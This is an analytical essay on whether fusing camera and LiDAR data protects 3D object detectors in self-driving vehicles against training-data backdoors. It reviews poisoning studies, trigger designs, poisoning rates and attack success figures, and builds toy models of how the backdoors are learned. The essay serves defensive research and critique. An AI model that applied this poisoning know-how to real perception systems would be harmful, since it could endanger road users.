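# Whether camera–LiDAR fusion limits backdoors in 3D object detection

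## How fused 3D detectors work and how a backdoor is planted in one

3D object detection means locating objects such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians in three-dimensional space from sensor data. Self-driving vehicles do this many times a second, using neural networks trained on annotated recordings of traffic. Many of these networks are fused detectors, which use data from both cameras and LiDAR, a kind of laser scanner. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network by altering some of its training data. The network works normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Then it makes the mistake the attacker chose, such as failing to detect a car.

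Some researchers hold that if an attacker can tamper with only one kind of input (one modality), such as the camera image, the untouched sensor limits the damage. Whether it does depends on how the network combines data from its sensors and on what it learns from the poisoned data.

### What the two sensors record

A LiDAR unit sends out infrared laser pulses and measures where they reflect from. Each reflection gives one point. *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) represents a point by its three coordinates and its reflectance, which is how strongly the surface returned the pulse. Other authors call this value intensity. Two surfaces of different materials in the same place can therefore give points that differ only in reflectance. All the points from one sweep form a point cloud. The points are accurately positioned but sparse, and a distant car may return only a handful.

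A camera image is the reverse case. It has a colour value at every pixel, so it captures lettering, lights and outlines that the laser misses, but it holds no direct measurement of distance. A pixel fixes a direction, and the object could lie anywhere along that ray. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*, put a number on the mismatch. With a common 32-beam scanner, fewer than 5% of camera features have a LiDAR point to go with them. (A feature is the list of numbers that an image network computes to describe a patch of the picture.)

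The detector produces 3D boxes from these inputs. Each box has a centre, a length, width and height, a heading, a class label such as "car", and a confidence score.

LiDAR contributes more to detection accuracy than the camera does. Liu and colleagues compared detectors on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving videos with six cameras and a LiDAR. A good camera-only detector of the time scored 41.6% in mean average precision (an accuracy score explained below), a good LiDAR-only detector 59.6%, and their fused detector 68.5%. Camera images can also correct LiDAR errors. *FastBEVFusion* (Sanitz, Gülsoylu and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene with containers of a kind that LiDAR-only detectors typically mistake for vehicles, and its fused detector correctly leaves them out. So a fused network without a backdoor already learns to let image evidence cancel an object that the point cloud suggests,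 which is close to what an attacker with a camera trigger wants.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, distinguishes complementary sensors, which observe different aspects of the world, from redundant ones, which observe the same quantity, so one can be used to check the other. Only redundancy gives a reason to expect a clean sensor to reveal errors in a corrupted one, but much of the gain from adding cameras to LiDAR comes from complementarity.

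### Point-level fusion

MVX-Net builds on VoxelNet, a LiDAR-only detector. VoxelNet divides the space around the vehicle into small blocks called voxels and groups the points by voxel. It describes each point by seven numbers, the original four plus the point's offset in three directions from the average position of the points in its voxel. A small network turns these into a longer list of features, and the voxel keeps the largest value of each feature among its points. Convolutional layers then pass information between neighbouring voxels. The last stage outputs a map of how probable an object is at each position and a second map with the measurements of its box.

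MVX-Net brings in the image at the very start. Sindagi and colleagues first trained an ordinary 2D detector on images and took the output of its last convolutional layer, which has 512 features for each location. The calibration between the two sensors determines where in the image each LiDAR point falls. The network looks up the features at that spot, compresses the 512 to 16, and appends them to the point's own seven numbers. From there VoxelNet runs much as before, on 23 numbers per point. This is point-level fusion. On moderately difficult cars it raised average precision from 65.7% to 73.3%. (A second version attaches image features to whole voxels and does slightly worse.)

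This 3D detector looks up image features only where the LiDAR returned a point, so a trigger in the image can reach it only through points that project onto or near the trigger. Nearby points are enough because each image feature summarises a patch much wider than one pixel. The trigger alters values among the 16 image numbers but leaves the seven numbers beside them unchanged.

A trigger in the point cloud takes a shorter path into the network than one in the image. It consists of extra points or changed intensities, which go straight into the voxels, and each of its points is given 16 features from the clean image at that location. Each voxel keeps only the largest value of each feature, so one unusual point can set some of the voxel's features however many ordinary points surround it. No step in the network tests whether a point's seven LiDAR values are consistent with its 16 image features.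 The network could learn such a test, but only if doing so lowered its loss on the training data.

### Bird's-eye-view fusion

Liu and colleagues designed BEVFusion to keep the camera features that have no matching LiDAR point. It gives each sensor its own encoder, then converts both results into maps seen from above.

A camera image doesn't give the distance to objects, so the network predicts, for each image feature, how probable each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres is. It places a copy of the feature at every one of those distances along the ray, scaled by the probability, and pools all the copies that land in the same cell of a grid on the ground. Six cameras yield about two million copies for a single moment. The LiDAR features are already in 3D, so the network only has to flatten them along the vertical. It then stacks the two maps so that each cell holds features from both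 sensors. A few convolutional layers mix these features and correct small misalignments caused by errors in the distance estimate. Finally, a detection head finds the centres of objects on the merged map and estimates their size, rotation and speed.

In this design, all of a camera trigger's features reach the map even if no LiDAR point lies behind the trigger, though they are spread along the ray and placed at whatever distance the network assigns them. They are first combined with the LiDAR features in the convolutional layers after stacking. A LiDAR trigger enters its own map in the cell where it physically sits, and is combined with the clean camera features in that cell and the cells around it. Several earlier designs froze the image network while training the rest, whereas Liu and colleagues trained everything together, so a false label can change the image encoder and the distance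 estimates as well as the layers that merge the maps. That ought to make a camera trigger easier to learn, although *BEVFusion* contains no attack experiments to test this.

The newer FastBEVFusion drops the distance estimate and spreads each image feature evenly along its ray. A single attention block then learns which image features are relevant to each part of the LiDAR map, and the network adds the original LiDAR map to the block's output. A trigger in the point cloud can therefore bypass the attention block, while a trigger in the image is subject to attention weights that depend partly on the LiDAR features.

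### Late fusion

Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor and merges only the boxes. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes a typical rule in which the system projects the LiDAR detector's 3D box into the image and matches it to a camera box if the two overlap enough. Overlap is measured as intersection over union, the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

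When each sensor has its own detector, a trigger in one sensor's data reaches only that detector. The other detector receives clean data and still reports the car, so the result depends on how the system combines their boxes. If it keeps only boxes that both detectors found, one miss deletes the car. If it keeps every box that either found, the car stays, but so does any phantom object that one detector reports. If the merged box takes its dimensions from the LiDAR detector, a trigger in the image cannot shrink it.

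When both detectors train on the same poisoned annotations, the one whose sensor data stayed clean also receives the false labels. Its input contains no trigger to associate with those labels, so they should act as label noise for that detector rather than plant a backdoor in it.

### Which designs are in use

*PointFusion* (2017) reported that self-driving cars with LiDAR and radar typically processed each sensor's data separately and merged the results late, using a hand-designed tracker such as a Kalman filter. Research has since moved towards merging inside the network. Sanitz and colleagues describe attaching image information to LiDAR points as the early approach. The later approaches they list merge objects found in each sensor's data, bird's-eye-view maps, or features that the network learns to align by itself. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) also reports growing attention to feature-level fusion.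 However, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review, finds that late fusion is still widely explored, mostly for LiDAR with cameras.

Bird's-eye-view fusion has also moved beyond the laboratory. Intel's *Release Notes* (2026) for its traffic-management software announce BEVFusion detection from cameras and LiDAR, for vehicles and roadside units. *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection* (Shahbaz and Agarwal, 2026) describes a competition entry that used the same kind of shared map to combine three roadside cameras with roadside and vehicle LiDAR. Autoware, an open-source driving system, also offers a BEVFusion module. According to its documentation, this is the system's first method to use images and LiDAR together for inference, but full integration is still to come.

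Companies with vehicles on the road publish less detail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and outputs both objects and internal features. This rules out a purely late-fusion design, but doesn't establish where in the network the sensor data is combined. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the opposite approach, in which one subsystem uses only cameras, another uses radar and LiDAR, and each builds a full model of the surroundings.

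The definitions below come from two studies of backdoor poisoning. They tested an older type of fused detector, mainly MVX-Net from 2019, that attaches image features to LiDAR data. Neither study tested bird's-eye-view fusion, so applying their results to it is an inference.

### The poisoned training objective

A detector learns from triples of a point cloud *L*, an image *I* and a label *y*, where the label lists the correct boxes. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make a loss ℓ small, the loss being a measure of how far the predicted boxes are from the label. After poisoning, the training set has a clean part and a poisoned part, and the training run minimises the sum

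$$\min_\theta \sum_{(L,I,y)\in D_{\text{clean}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(L,I),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(L',I',y^*)\in D_{\text{poison}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(L',I'),\,y^*\big)$$

where *y*\* is the false label the attacker wrote. For a single-modality trigger, one of the two inputs in the second term stays as it was. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, change the image and keep the point cloud, so that *L*′ = *L*. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *MOBA*, do the opposite and leave the image clean. The attacker never carries out the minimisation. The victim does, by training as usual on data that happen to be mixed.

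Suppose the attacker uses a camera trigger to make cars vanish from the detector's output. Car-shaped clusters of points are labeled with a box in the clean frames but not in the poisoned ones, and the patch in the image is what reliably distinguishes the two cases. If the network's output doesn't depend on the patch, its loss stays high on either the clean or the poisoned frames. It can lower both losses by using the patch, and ordinary training is very good at finding such dependencies. The clean point cloud in the poisoned frames does not correct the error, because the network is trained to match the label even when the points show a car.

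This is dirty-label poisoning, since it falsifies annotations. Clean-label poisoning leaves them correct and has to create the association by other means.

### What the attacker can do

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about the attacker's powers, is nearly the same in both studies. The attacker alters a small part of the training data, but doesn't control the training run or know the network's architecture or parameters. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi and colleagues describe an attack through the public data supply chain, in which the attacker modifies existing frames of an open dataset and releases it again, and a developer trains on that version. Later the attacker drives a car that carries the physical trigger, and nearby vehicles with the compromised detector misjudge that car. The attacker in *MOBA* also knows the wavelength of the victim's LiDAR, which manufacturers' data sheets often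 disclose.

Two of these assumptions deserve some suspicion. Both studies set the poisoning rate, the share of training samples the attacker has altered, at 15% in their main experiments. That is roughly 550 frames in the dataset they use, which is a substantial intrusion. In *BadFusion*, Chaturvedi and colleagues also tailor their trigger to detectors that look up image features at LiDAR points, so their attacker assumes the family of architecture, even if not the exact architecture.

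Poisoning public data is less useful against models trained on private data. Autoware's BEVFusion model, for example, was trained on about 35,000 LiDAR frames from a company's internal database. An attacker would need access to that company's recordings and annotations, which is probably harder than tampering with a public download.

### Attack goals, data and scores

Both studies examine two kinds of attack. In a resizing attack, the detector still finds the car but gives its box the wrong size, usually too small. In a disappearance attack, the detector misses the car.

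The studies disagree about how to falsify the label when the attack is meant to make an object disappear. *MOBA* deletes the object's box. *BadFusion* moves the box to a different distance instead, arguing that a missing box leaves the training loss with nothing to act on. That argument looks too strong, since a detector's loss normally also penalises boxes predicted where the label has none. Deletion worked at least on the LiDAR-only VoxelNet, where *MOBA*'s method made 95.33% of boxes vanish.

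*BadFusion* and *MOBA* both take their training data from KITTI, a set of European street recordings with synchronised camera and LiDAR frames. KITTI has 7,481 frames with public labels and 7,518 test frames whose labels are withheld. Researchers therefore usually split the publicly labelled frames into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation, and both studies follow that split. *BadFusion* tests on the validation frames, whereas *MOBA* tests on roughly 500 samples recorded for the study with real objects as triggers.

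Three scores recur:

- **Clean mAP** is the poisoned network's mean average precision on data without the trigger. The attacker wants it high, so that nobody notices anything wrong.
- **Poisoned mAP** is the same score with the trigger present, measured against the true boxes. The attacker wants it low.
- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test objects on which the planted behaviour appears.

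Average precision counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box passes a threshold, which Sindagi and colleagues set at 0.7 for their main KITTI results. It summarises the share of predictions that are correct as the detector recovers more of the real objects, and mAP is its mean over object classes. If a resizing attack shrinks a box by a tenth in each dimension around the same centre, the overlap is 0.9³, about 0.73, which still passes. If it shrinks the box by a fifth, the overlap falls to about 0.51, and the car counts as missed even though the detector reports it in the right place. A poisoned mAP near zero therefore does not mean that the detector has stopped finding the cars.

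For disappearance attacks, *BadFusion* and *MOBA* both measure attack success rate (ASR) by counting the boxes that vanish. For resizing attacks, *BadFusion* defines ASR as the ratio of box sizes decreased under the trigger, while *MOBA* defines it as the proportion by which the sizes shrink. Read literally, *MOBA*'s definition measures the amount of shrinkage rather than the share of objects affected, though the paper also describes ASR generally as the percentage of samples on which the backdoor activates.

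*BadFusion* evaluates only cars in KITTI's "easy" category that a clean network already detects accurately, so its absolute figures are weak evidence of performance in ordinary traffic. An unpoisoned MVX-Net scores 93.75% on these cars, compared with 85.5% for easy cars in Sindagi and colleagues' own evaluation.

### Attacks on an honestly trained detector

Most published attacks on vehicle perception change the input to a normally trained network during use, without poisoning its training. LiDAR spoofing, for example, fires laser signals at the victim's scanner to create points where there is no object, or makes a real object's points disappear. Adversarial examples are objects or patterns that the attacker optimises until an existing network makes errors on them. Chaturvedi and colleagues stress in *MOBA* that spoofing needs synchronised hardware and a line of sight during the attack, while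 a backdoor needs access to the training data beforehand and then only a passive object.

Because of this difference, experiments showing that fusion limits spoofing or adversarial patches are weak evidence that it limits backdoors. A detector trained on clean data has learned from frames in which both sensors recorded the same scene and the label was correct. If an attacker corrupts one sensor, the resulting conflict is new to the network, and its response is a by-product of normal training. A poisoned detector has been trained on that same conflict hundreds of times, each time with the label the attacker chose.

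Showing the trigger to a detector trained on clean data separates the backdoor's effect from the trigger's own effect. A sticker or an added object might hide part of a car or confuse the network even without a backdoor, and only the damage beyond that comes from poisoning. In its main comparison, *BadFusion* reports clean mAP for the clean detectors but not poisoned mAP or ASR, so its headline success rates lack this baseline.

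## The argument that a second sensor protects, premise by premise

The first study of backdoors in LiDAR object detection, *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), also proposed a second sensor as a remedy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 14% of the training samples for PIXOR, a detector that uses only LiDAR, to make it miss any car with a certain kind of object on its roof. They tried two strategies. The basic one adds this trigger to two-thirds of the cars in each poisoned sample and deletes those cars' boxes, which a person checking the annotations could notice. The stealthier one leaves the real cars and their boxes alone and adds fake clusters of points that carry the trigger and have no box. These clusters don't look like cars to a person, but the network computes features for them that are similar to those of cars.

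For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards a black sedan that carried the trigger. Over 187 samples, the detector missed the sedan 96% of the time when poisoned with the basic strategy and 94% with the stealthier one. Without the trigger, the poisoned detector's recall (the share of real objects it finds) was only 6 to 7 percentage points below that of a clean detector. The samples all show the same sedan in the same surroundings, so they are better evidence that the trigger works outside a simulation than of how often it would work in traffic.

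Zhang and colleagues then call sensor fusion a "straightforward" defence. By combining results from its LiDAR, cameras and radar, a vehicle might find the car that the LiDAR detector missed. But they note that cameras and radar are open to attack too, so an attacker could target all the sensors. They left fused systems, and triggers with a part for each sensor, to future work. They instead measured the effect of training on extra frames in which correctly labelled cars carry assorted objects on their roofs. This lowered the attack's success rate from 94% to 77%, or to 72% when all the extra objects had the trigger's general shape.

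Proposing fusion without testing it has since become common. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that the fusion method can handle the attack in question. They blame a "false assumption that fusion inherently provides security".

That criticism is fair, but their review contains little about backdoors in fused detectors. It classes only three of the 48 studies as data poisoning, and each of those targets a single sensor. In their own demonstration, Khan and colleagues inserted a matching phantom pedestrian into an image and its point cloud, and a pre-trained detector reported the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74. Since both inputs were false, the result can't show whether a clean input from one sensor would have helped. They describe the detector as a PointPillars fusion model, although standard PointPillars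 uses only LiDAR.

The reasoning behind the proposals is clearest in a 2021 poster by researchers who wanted to refute it. Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, write that fusion can improve security as long as the attacker does not reach every source at once, because the system can in theory always rely on a source that is still clean. Applied to a backdoor, this needs four premises:

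1. The trigger reaches only one sensor.
2. The other sensor still provides evidence of the object.
3. The fused detector lets that evidence prevail.
4. Training on poisoned data does not change this.

### Does the trigger reach only one sensor?

A solid object on the road reflects laser pulses and also appears in the camera image, so a single object can attack both sensors without any poisoning. The 2021 poster demonstrated this with an object whose shape was optimised by an algorithm. The object went undetected in at least 91% of cases across four fusion systems from the open-source driving platforms Apollo and Autoware.AI. In a driving simulator, the victim vehicle crashed into it in all 100 runs. *Agent-OBJ* (2026), which also involved no poisoning, reports that a single plausible 3D object can degrade both camera-only and camera–LiDAR detectors.

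Physical triggers have the same property, since the object on the sedan's roof was visible to any camera. In *Mirage*, Parsons and Li (2026) describe an attacker who only places a physical object where data-collection vehicles will drive past. They tested the idea digitally on LiDAR-only detectors. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, PointPillars classified 73% of triggered pedestrians and cyclists as cars. If the collection vehicle also had a camera, its images would probably contain the object too, and a fused detector could learn the trigger from both inputs.

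However, an object that both sensors record may be a trigger for only one of them. A backdoor responds to whatever the training data linked to the attacker's label. Suppose the attacker edits only the point clouds of an existing dataset, as Chaturvedi and colleagues do in *MOBA*. The images in the poisoned frames don't contain the object, so the network can't learn to associate its appearance with the attacker's label. When a car on the road carries the object, the camera image still contains plenty of evidence of a car.

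An attacker can confine a trigger to one sensor, but someone who can rewrite a dataset's point clouds and annotations can usually rewrite its images as well. The premise that a trigger affects only one sensor is most likely to hold where different organisations supply the images and the point clouds, or where the attacker has a reason to leave one of them untouched.

### Does the other sensor still show the object?

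A clean sensor can't correct an error about a car that it barely detects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera-only and one LiDAR-only detector on the nuScenes validation data, without any attack, and recorded which of the two found each of 187,544 objects. Both detectors found 52.1% of the cars. The LiDAR detector alone found another 19.6%, the camera detector alone found 5.3%, and neither found the remaining 23.0%.

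These figures give a rough idea of how often one sensor could stand in for the other. Of the cars that the LiDAR detector found, the camera detector also found 73%. In the other direction the share is 91%. The gap widens with distance, as the same calculation for all types of object shows:

| Distance from the vehicle | Share of LiDAR detections that the camera also found | Share of camera detections that LiDAR also found |
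|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 84% | 87% |
| 10–30 m | 67% | 80% |
| 30–50 m | 53% | 80% |
| over 50 m | 50% | 83% |

A clean LiDAR is a fairly steady backup at every range, but beyond 30 metres a clean camera detects only about half of the objects that the LiDAR detects. Objects at that distance matter because a vehicle at 108 km/h travels 30 metres in one second. On this premise alone, fusion should protect better against a trigger in the image than against one in the point cloud.

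However, when a camera-only detector misses a car, the image may still contain some evidence of it that is too weak to produce a box by itself. A fused network can add that evidence to the LiDAR data. The percentages also depend on the two detectors chosen, and better detectors would overlap more.

Whether the clean sensor protects also depends on the attacker's goal. It only has to show that an object is there to defeat a disappearance attack, but it has to show how large the object is to defeat a resizing attack, and an image shows size less well than a point cloud does. The study's matching rule accepts a box with an overlap of just over 0.3 as seen from above, so it is a weak test of whether the clean sensor would get the size right.

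### Does the clean evidence prevail?

Even strong evidence helps only if the network gives it enough weight. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested this on models trained without backdoors. One model detected objects in the KITTI dataset using a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map from stereo cameras. When they optimised a small change to one input and left the other two clean, the altered input could outweigh both and make the model fail. Across their experiments, three-input models did not always do better than single-input models under the same attack.

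Losing data from one sensor does less harm, but the clean sensor still compensates only in part. In *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) removed 90% of the LiDAR points, and the fused detector's mAP fell from 68.5% to 50.1%. When they obscured the camera images instead, it fell to 65.7%. Missing points are an easier problem than a trigger because they contain no misleading signal.

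Yang and colleagues then showed that training can change how a fused model handles a conflict between inputs. They added a small network that compares the features from all the inputs and estimates the probability that each one is the inconsistent input, as well as the probability that they all agree. A new fusion layer merges the features in several ways, each time leaving out a different input, and weights the results by those probabilities. They trained these added parts on attacked inputs with correct labels. Object detection under attack improved by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy on clean data.

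So a fused detector can rely on the clean data over the altered data, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will. The result may also be harder to reproduce with only a camera and a LiDAR, because it takes at least three inputs for the clean ones to outvote an altered one. A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault, unless the altered data look abnormal on their own.

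It is also hard to check in advance which sensor a given detector will rely on. Cao, Jaber and colleagues point out that learned weights determine how much a fused detector relies on each sensor at each location, and that nobody can query those weights before deployment. They propose an explicit map of each sensor's reliability, calculated from distance, direction and the density of LiDAR points, which raised mAP by up to 1.3 points. The map was not designed to catch triggers and probably wouldn't, because none of its three inputs measures whether the sensors agree. A trigger made of extra points might even raise the LiDAR's reliability rating.

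### Does poisoned training leave this intact?

The evidence on the third premise comes from detectors trained on unpoisoned data. But Parsons and Li write that when an attacker falsifies the annotations, the supervision signal carries the association between trigger and target "directly into the model". Training then rewards a fused network for ignoring the clean image whenever the trigger is present.

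A toy model with invented numbers makes this easier to follow. Let the detector compute a score *s* for one location and report a car when *s* is above zero:

$$s = -1 + 3\ell + 2c - wt$$

Here *ℓ* is 1 if the point cloud contains a car and 0 otherwise, *c* is the same for the image, and *t* is 1 if the trigger is present in the point cloud. The weight *w* is how strongly the trigger counts against a detection, and it is zero in a detector trained on clean data.

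An ordinary car scores −1 + 3 + 2 = 4. If an attacker with no access to the training data erases the car from the point cloud, the score drops to −1 + 2 = 1 and the detector still reports the car. The second sensor does protect against this attack.

A backdoor attacker leaves the car in the point cloud and relies on *w*, the trigger's weight. In a LiDAR-only version of the model, the car scores 2, so the trigger works once *w* exceeds 2. In the fused version, *w* has to exceed 4. The camera doubles the weight required, but *w* is learned, and training on the false labels increases it.

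The detector converts a score *s* into a confidence between 0 and 1 using σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). With the usual logarithmic loss, a triggered car labelled as absent pushes *w* upwards with a force of σ(4 − *w*). At the start this is 0.98, compared with 0.88 in the LiDAR-only version. The initial push is stronger because the clean image moves the prediction further from the false label. Clean frames don't counteract it, since *t* is zero in them and *w* has no effect on their scores. By the time *w* reaches 8, the detector's confidence in a triggered car is below 2%.

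If the other weights stay fixed and training proceeds in small steps, the fused version of the toy model takes about 1.7 times as long as the LiDAR-only version to reach the point where the trigger hides the car. The second sensor therefore delays the backdoor in this model but does not prevent it. The delay could still protect a real detector, because the poisoned frames may be few, the trigger may return only a handful of points, and training methods often penalise large weights. But a real network, unlike the toy model, could learn to switch off the camera's contribution when the trigger is present, so the trigger would not have to outweigh it. Only experiments on fused detectors can settle which effect is larger.

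The argument also assumes that image and label conflict in the poisoned frames, but some poisoning strategies don't create that conflict. The stealthier strategy from 2022 attaches the trigger to fake clusters of points. If the attacker leaves the images alone, the images show no car where the clusters are, which agrees with the label, since it has no box there either. In the toy model a fake cluster scores 2, so training that stops at *w* = 3 suppresses it. A real car with the trigger would still score 4 − 3 = 1, and the detector would report it. A strategy that made a LiDAR-only detector miss 94% of the time might therefore do much worse against a fused one.

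A clean camera should weaken clean-label poisoning, the kind used in *Mirage*, even more. This attack attaches the trigger to cars that are correctly labelled as cars, to teach the network to treat the trigger as a sign of a car. The network learns to rely on the trigger only as far as the other evidence fails to explain the label. In the toy model, the LiDAR-only version has a confidence of 0.88 in an ordinary car, which leaves a gap of 0.12 for the trigger to help close. Adding the camera shrinks the gap to 0.02.

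When the attacker later puts the trigger on a pedestrian, the camera image contradicts it, and the network has not been trained to favour the trigger in such a conflict. But Parsons and Li optimise their trigger to produce the features of a car by itself, so it depends less on training. They did not test a fused detector, so the attack's weakness against one is a prediction.

### Separate detectors trained on the same false labels

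Zhang and colleagues suggested aggregating the results of all the sensors, which is late fusion. Their suggestion is more convincing for late fusion than for networks that merge features, because the false labels should be only noise to a detector whose own data stayed clean. A small calculation shows that such noise does little harm.

Take a camera-only detector that trains on the same annotations as a poisoned LiDAR detector, and suppose that 15% of its cars, chosen at random, are labelled as absent. Its images never contain the trigger, so nothing in them distinguishes these cars from the rest. The best it can do is to give every car the same confidence *p*, and its average loss per car is then

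$$-0.85\ln p - 0.15\ln(1-p)$$

This effect is smallest at *p* = 0.85. The detector assigns somewhat lower confidence to every car, but an attacker can't use the trigger to make it miss one. With a threshold of 0.5, it still reports cars whether or not the trigger is in the point cloud. The effect would be even smaller at the 2022 study's poisoning rate. Deleting the boxes of two-thirds of the cars in 14% of the samples removes about 9% of all car boxes if cars are spread evenly across samples, which would leave the camera detector about 91% confident.

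This result depends on the false labels being unrelated to anything in the camera images. If the poisoned cars share a colour or location, the camera detector can learn that feature as a trigger. It can also learn the original trigger if that is a real object the camera recorded during data collection, and both detectors may then have a backdoor.

The LiDAR detector still misses the triggered car. Even a combining rule that keeps every camera box can restore only the cars that the camera detector finds. In the nuScenes figures, these are about 73% of the cars that the LiDAR detector would have found without the trigger.

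## A trigger present only in the point cloud

In *MOBA*, published at the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, Chaturvedi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether clean camera images stop a LiDAR backdoor. They trained LiDAR-only detectors and a fused detector on point clouds containing the trigger, so the two types can be compared.

### How the test worked

In the main experiments, Chaturvedi and colleagues added a simulated trigger to the point clouds of cars in 15% of KITTI's training frames and shrank or deleted the cars' boxes. The paired images showed the cars with nothing attached.

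For testing, they built a rig with a camera and a LiDAR arranged as in KITTI. They attached a physical version of the trigger, disguised as a common car sticker, to a vehicle and recorded about 500 synchronised pairs of images and point clouds from various distances and angles. They then annotated the correct boxes by hand.

This is harder for the attacker than pasting the trigger into more KITTI frames, because the detector was not trained on this car, this camera or this make of LiDAR. It also makes the errors harder to explain, since a new sensor or a slightly wrong calibration can distort a box even if the backdoor does nothing.

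### The same attack with and without a camera

At 15% poisoning, the resizing attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.87% on VoxelNet, 94.00% on SECOND and 90.23% on PointPillars, all of which use only LiDAR. On the fused detector, MVX-Net, the ASR was 95.91%. The 93.50% in *MOBA*'s abstract is the average of these four rates, so it mostly reflects results from detectors without a camera.

VoxelNet is the natural comparison for MVX-Net, which builds on it. These are the results that Chaturvedi and colleagues report for the two:

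| Attack and poisoning rate | ASR on VoxelNet (LiDAR only) | ASR on MVX-Net (LiDAR and camera) |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing, 15% | 93.87% | 95.91% |
| Resizing, 10% | 90% | 69% |
| Resizing, 5% | 70% | 65% |
| Disappearance, 15% | 95.33% | 58.33% |

At 15% poisoning, the clean camera did not stop the resizing attack. It also didn't help against two weaker versions, for which Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the detectors on simulations that matched the physical trigger less closely. These versions succeeded 84.35% and 79.59% of the time on VoxelNet, and 81.63% and 79.59% on MVX-Net. One of them succeeded only 57.14% of the time on SECOND and 53.06% on PointPillars, so the choice of LiDAR network mattered more here than the presence of a camera.

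Fusion looks better at the lower poisoning rates. With 10% of the frames poisoned, the attack did 21 percentage points worse on MVX-Net than on VoxelNet. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 15% results suggests that an attacker would need to poison about 14% of the frames to reach 90% on MVX-Net, compared with 10% on VoxelNet, a difference of about 145 frames. This makes the attack harder, but probably not prohibitively so for someone who can already rewrite several hundred frames and their labels.

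A camera that supplies evidence against the false label would produce this kind of delay. But the gap at 5% is only five points, and it's not obvious why the camera should help so much more at 10%. Each result also seems to come from a single trained network. Two networks trained on the same data can learn a backdoor to different degrees, and the study doesn't measure that variation.

The AAAI version of *MOBA* includes only the MVX-Net results for the resizing attack at a 15% poisoning rate. The results that favour fusion, which cover lower poisoning rates and the disappearance attack, are in the appendix of a longer version.

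### How many samples the percentages rest on

Chaturvedi and colleagues recorded about 500 samples, but their attack success rates seem to be based on far fewer. MVX-Net's 95.91% is 47 out of 49, and VoxelNet's 93.87% is 46 out of 49. The study's four other resizing results for MVX-Net at 15% poisoning match 31, 39, 40 and 45 out of 49.

The results by viewing angle also fit a total of 49. The 91.67% from the left matches 11 out of 12, the 88.88% from straight behind the sensor's line of view matches 8 out of 9, and the 96.42% from the right matches 27 out of 28. These add up to 46 out of 49, which is VoxelNet's score. The study never states the total, so this is an inference, but that many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

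If it is right, the fused detector did worse than VoxelNet at 15% by a single sample. Standard 95% confidence intervals run from about 86% to 99% for MVX-Net and 83% to 98% for VoxelNet. The data therefore support the claim that fusion gave no large protection at this rate, but don't establish that it made things worse.

The gap at 10% would be about ten samples, 44 against 34. Sampling error would produce a gap that large only 1–2% of the time. At 5% the gap would be two samples, too small to be evidence of a difference. These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat the samples as independent. Recordings of the same vehicle on the same rig resemble one another, so 49 of them carry less information than recordings of 49 different cars in traffic would.

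### The disappearance results

Fusion appears to help most against the disappearance attack, where the attack success rate drops from 95.33% on VoxelNet to 58.33% on MVX-Net, although the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

In their discussion of VoxelNet, Chaturvedi and colleagues call the resizing attack's 93.87% the highest ASR, which can't be true if the disappearance attack reached 95.33%. They describe disappearance as the harder goal and say it cut mAP on triggered samples by over 95%. For MVX-Net, they report both an ASR of 58.33% and a 99.77% fall in mAP. VoxelNet's 95.33% is most likely also a fall in mAP, printed in a column meant for ASR. An ASR of 95.33% would require at least 107 objects, which also supports this explanation.

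In at least one other slip of this sort, the text swaps the scores of two earlier attacks on VoxelNet and presents them as averages over three detectors.

If the 95.33% is a fall in mAP, VoxelNet's ASR for disappearance is unknown. The proper comparison would then be 95.33% with 99.77%, and the fused detector would have done slightly worse. If the table is correct as printed, the camera prevented more than a third of the disappearances. It is unclear from the published figures which reading is right, so the disappearance result is weak evidence that fusion helps.

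MVX-Net's two figures also seem inconsistent. If 58.33% of the triggered cars had vanished and the detector had reported the other 41.67% correctly, the mAP would have kept roughly 42% of its original value. Since it fell by 99.77%, either nearly all the boxes that did not vanish must have been too inaccurate to count, or the detector must have ranked many false boxes above them.

The mismatch between ASR and mAP also occurs without a camera. In the resizing attack on PointPillars, one of the cruder simulations had an ASR of only 53.06%, yet mAP fell to 0.20%. Almost every box was wrong, but only about half counted as successes for the attacker. With fusion, one possible explanation is that the clean image supplied enough evidence for the detector to keep a box, while the triggered point cloud distorted its position or size.

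The 58.33% therefore probably understates the safety risk. A vehicle that plans its path around the detector's boxes could hit a car that has not disappeared, if the detector reports that car in the wrong place or at half its length.

Chaturvedi and colleagues report a clean mAP of about 90% for the LiDAR-only detectors, but they don't report how well the poisoned MVX-Net performed on the new recordings without a trigger. That figure would help because some of MVX-Net's errors may come from an unfamiliar camera, which the LiDAR-only detectors don't use.

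### The missing baseline

Chaturvedi and colleagues do not report how often the poisoned detectors shrink a box when there is no trigger, though they recorded the vehicle without one and so had the data to check. Without this figure, nobody can tell what attack success rate an attack with no effect would get.

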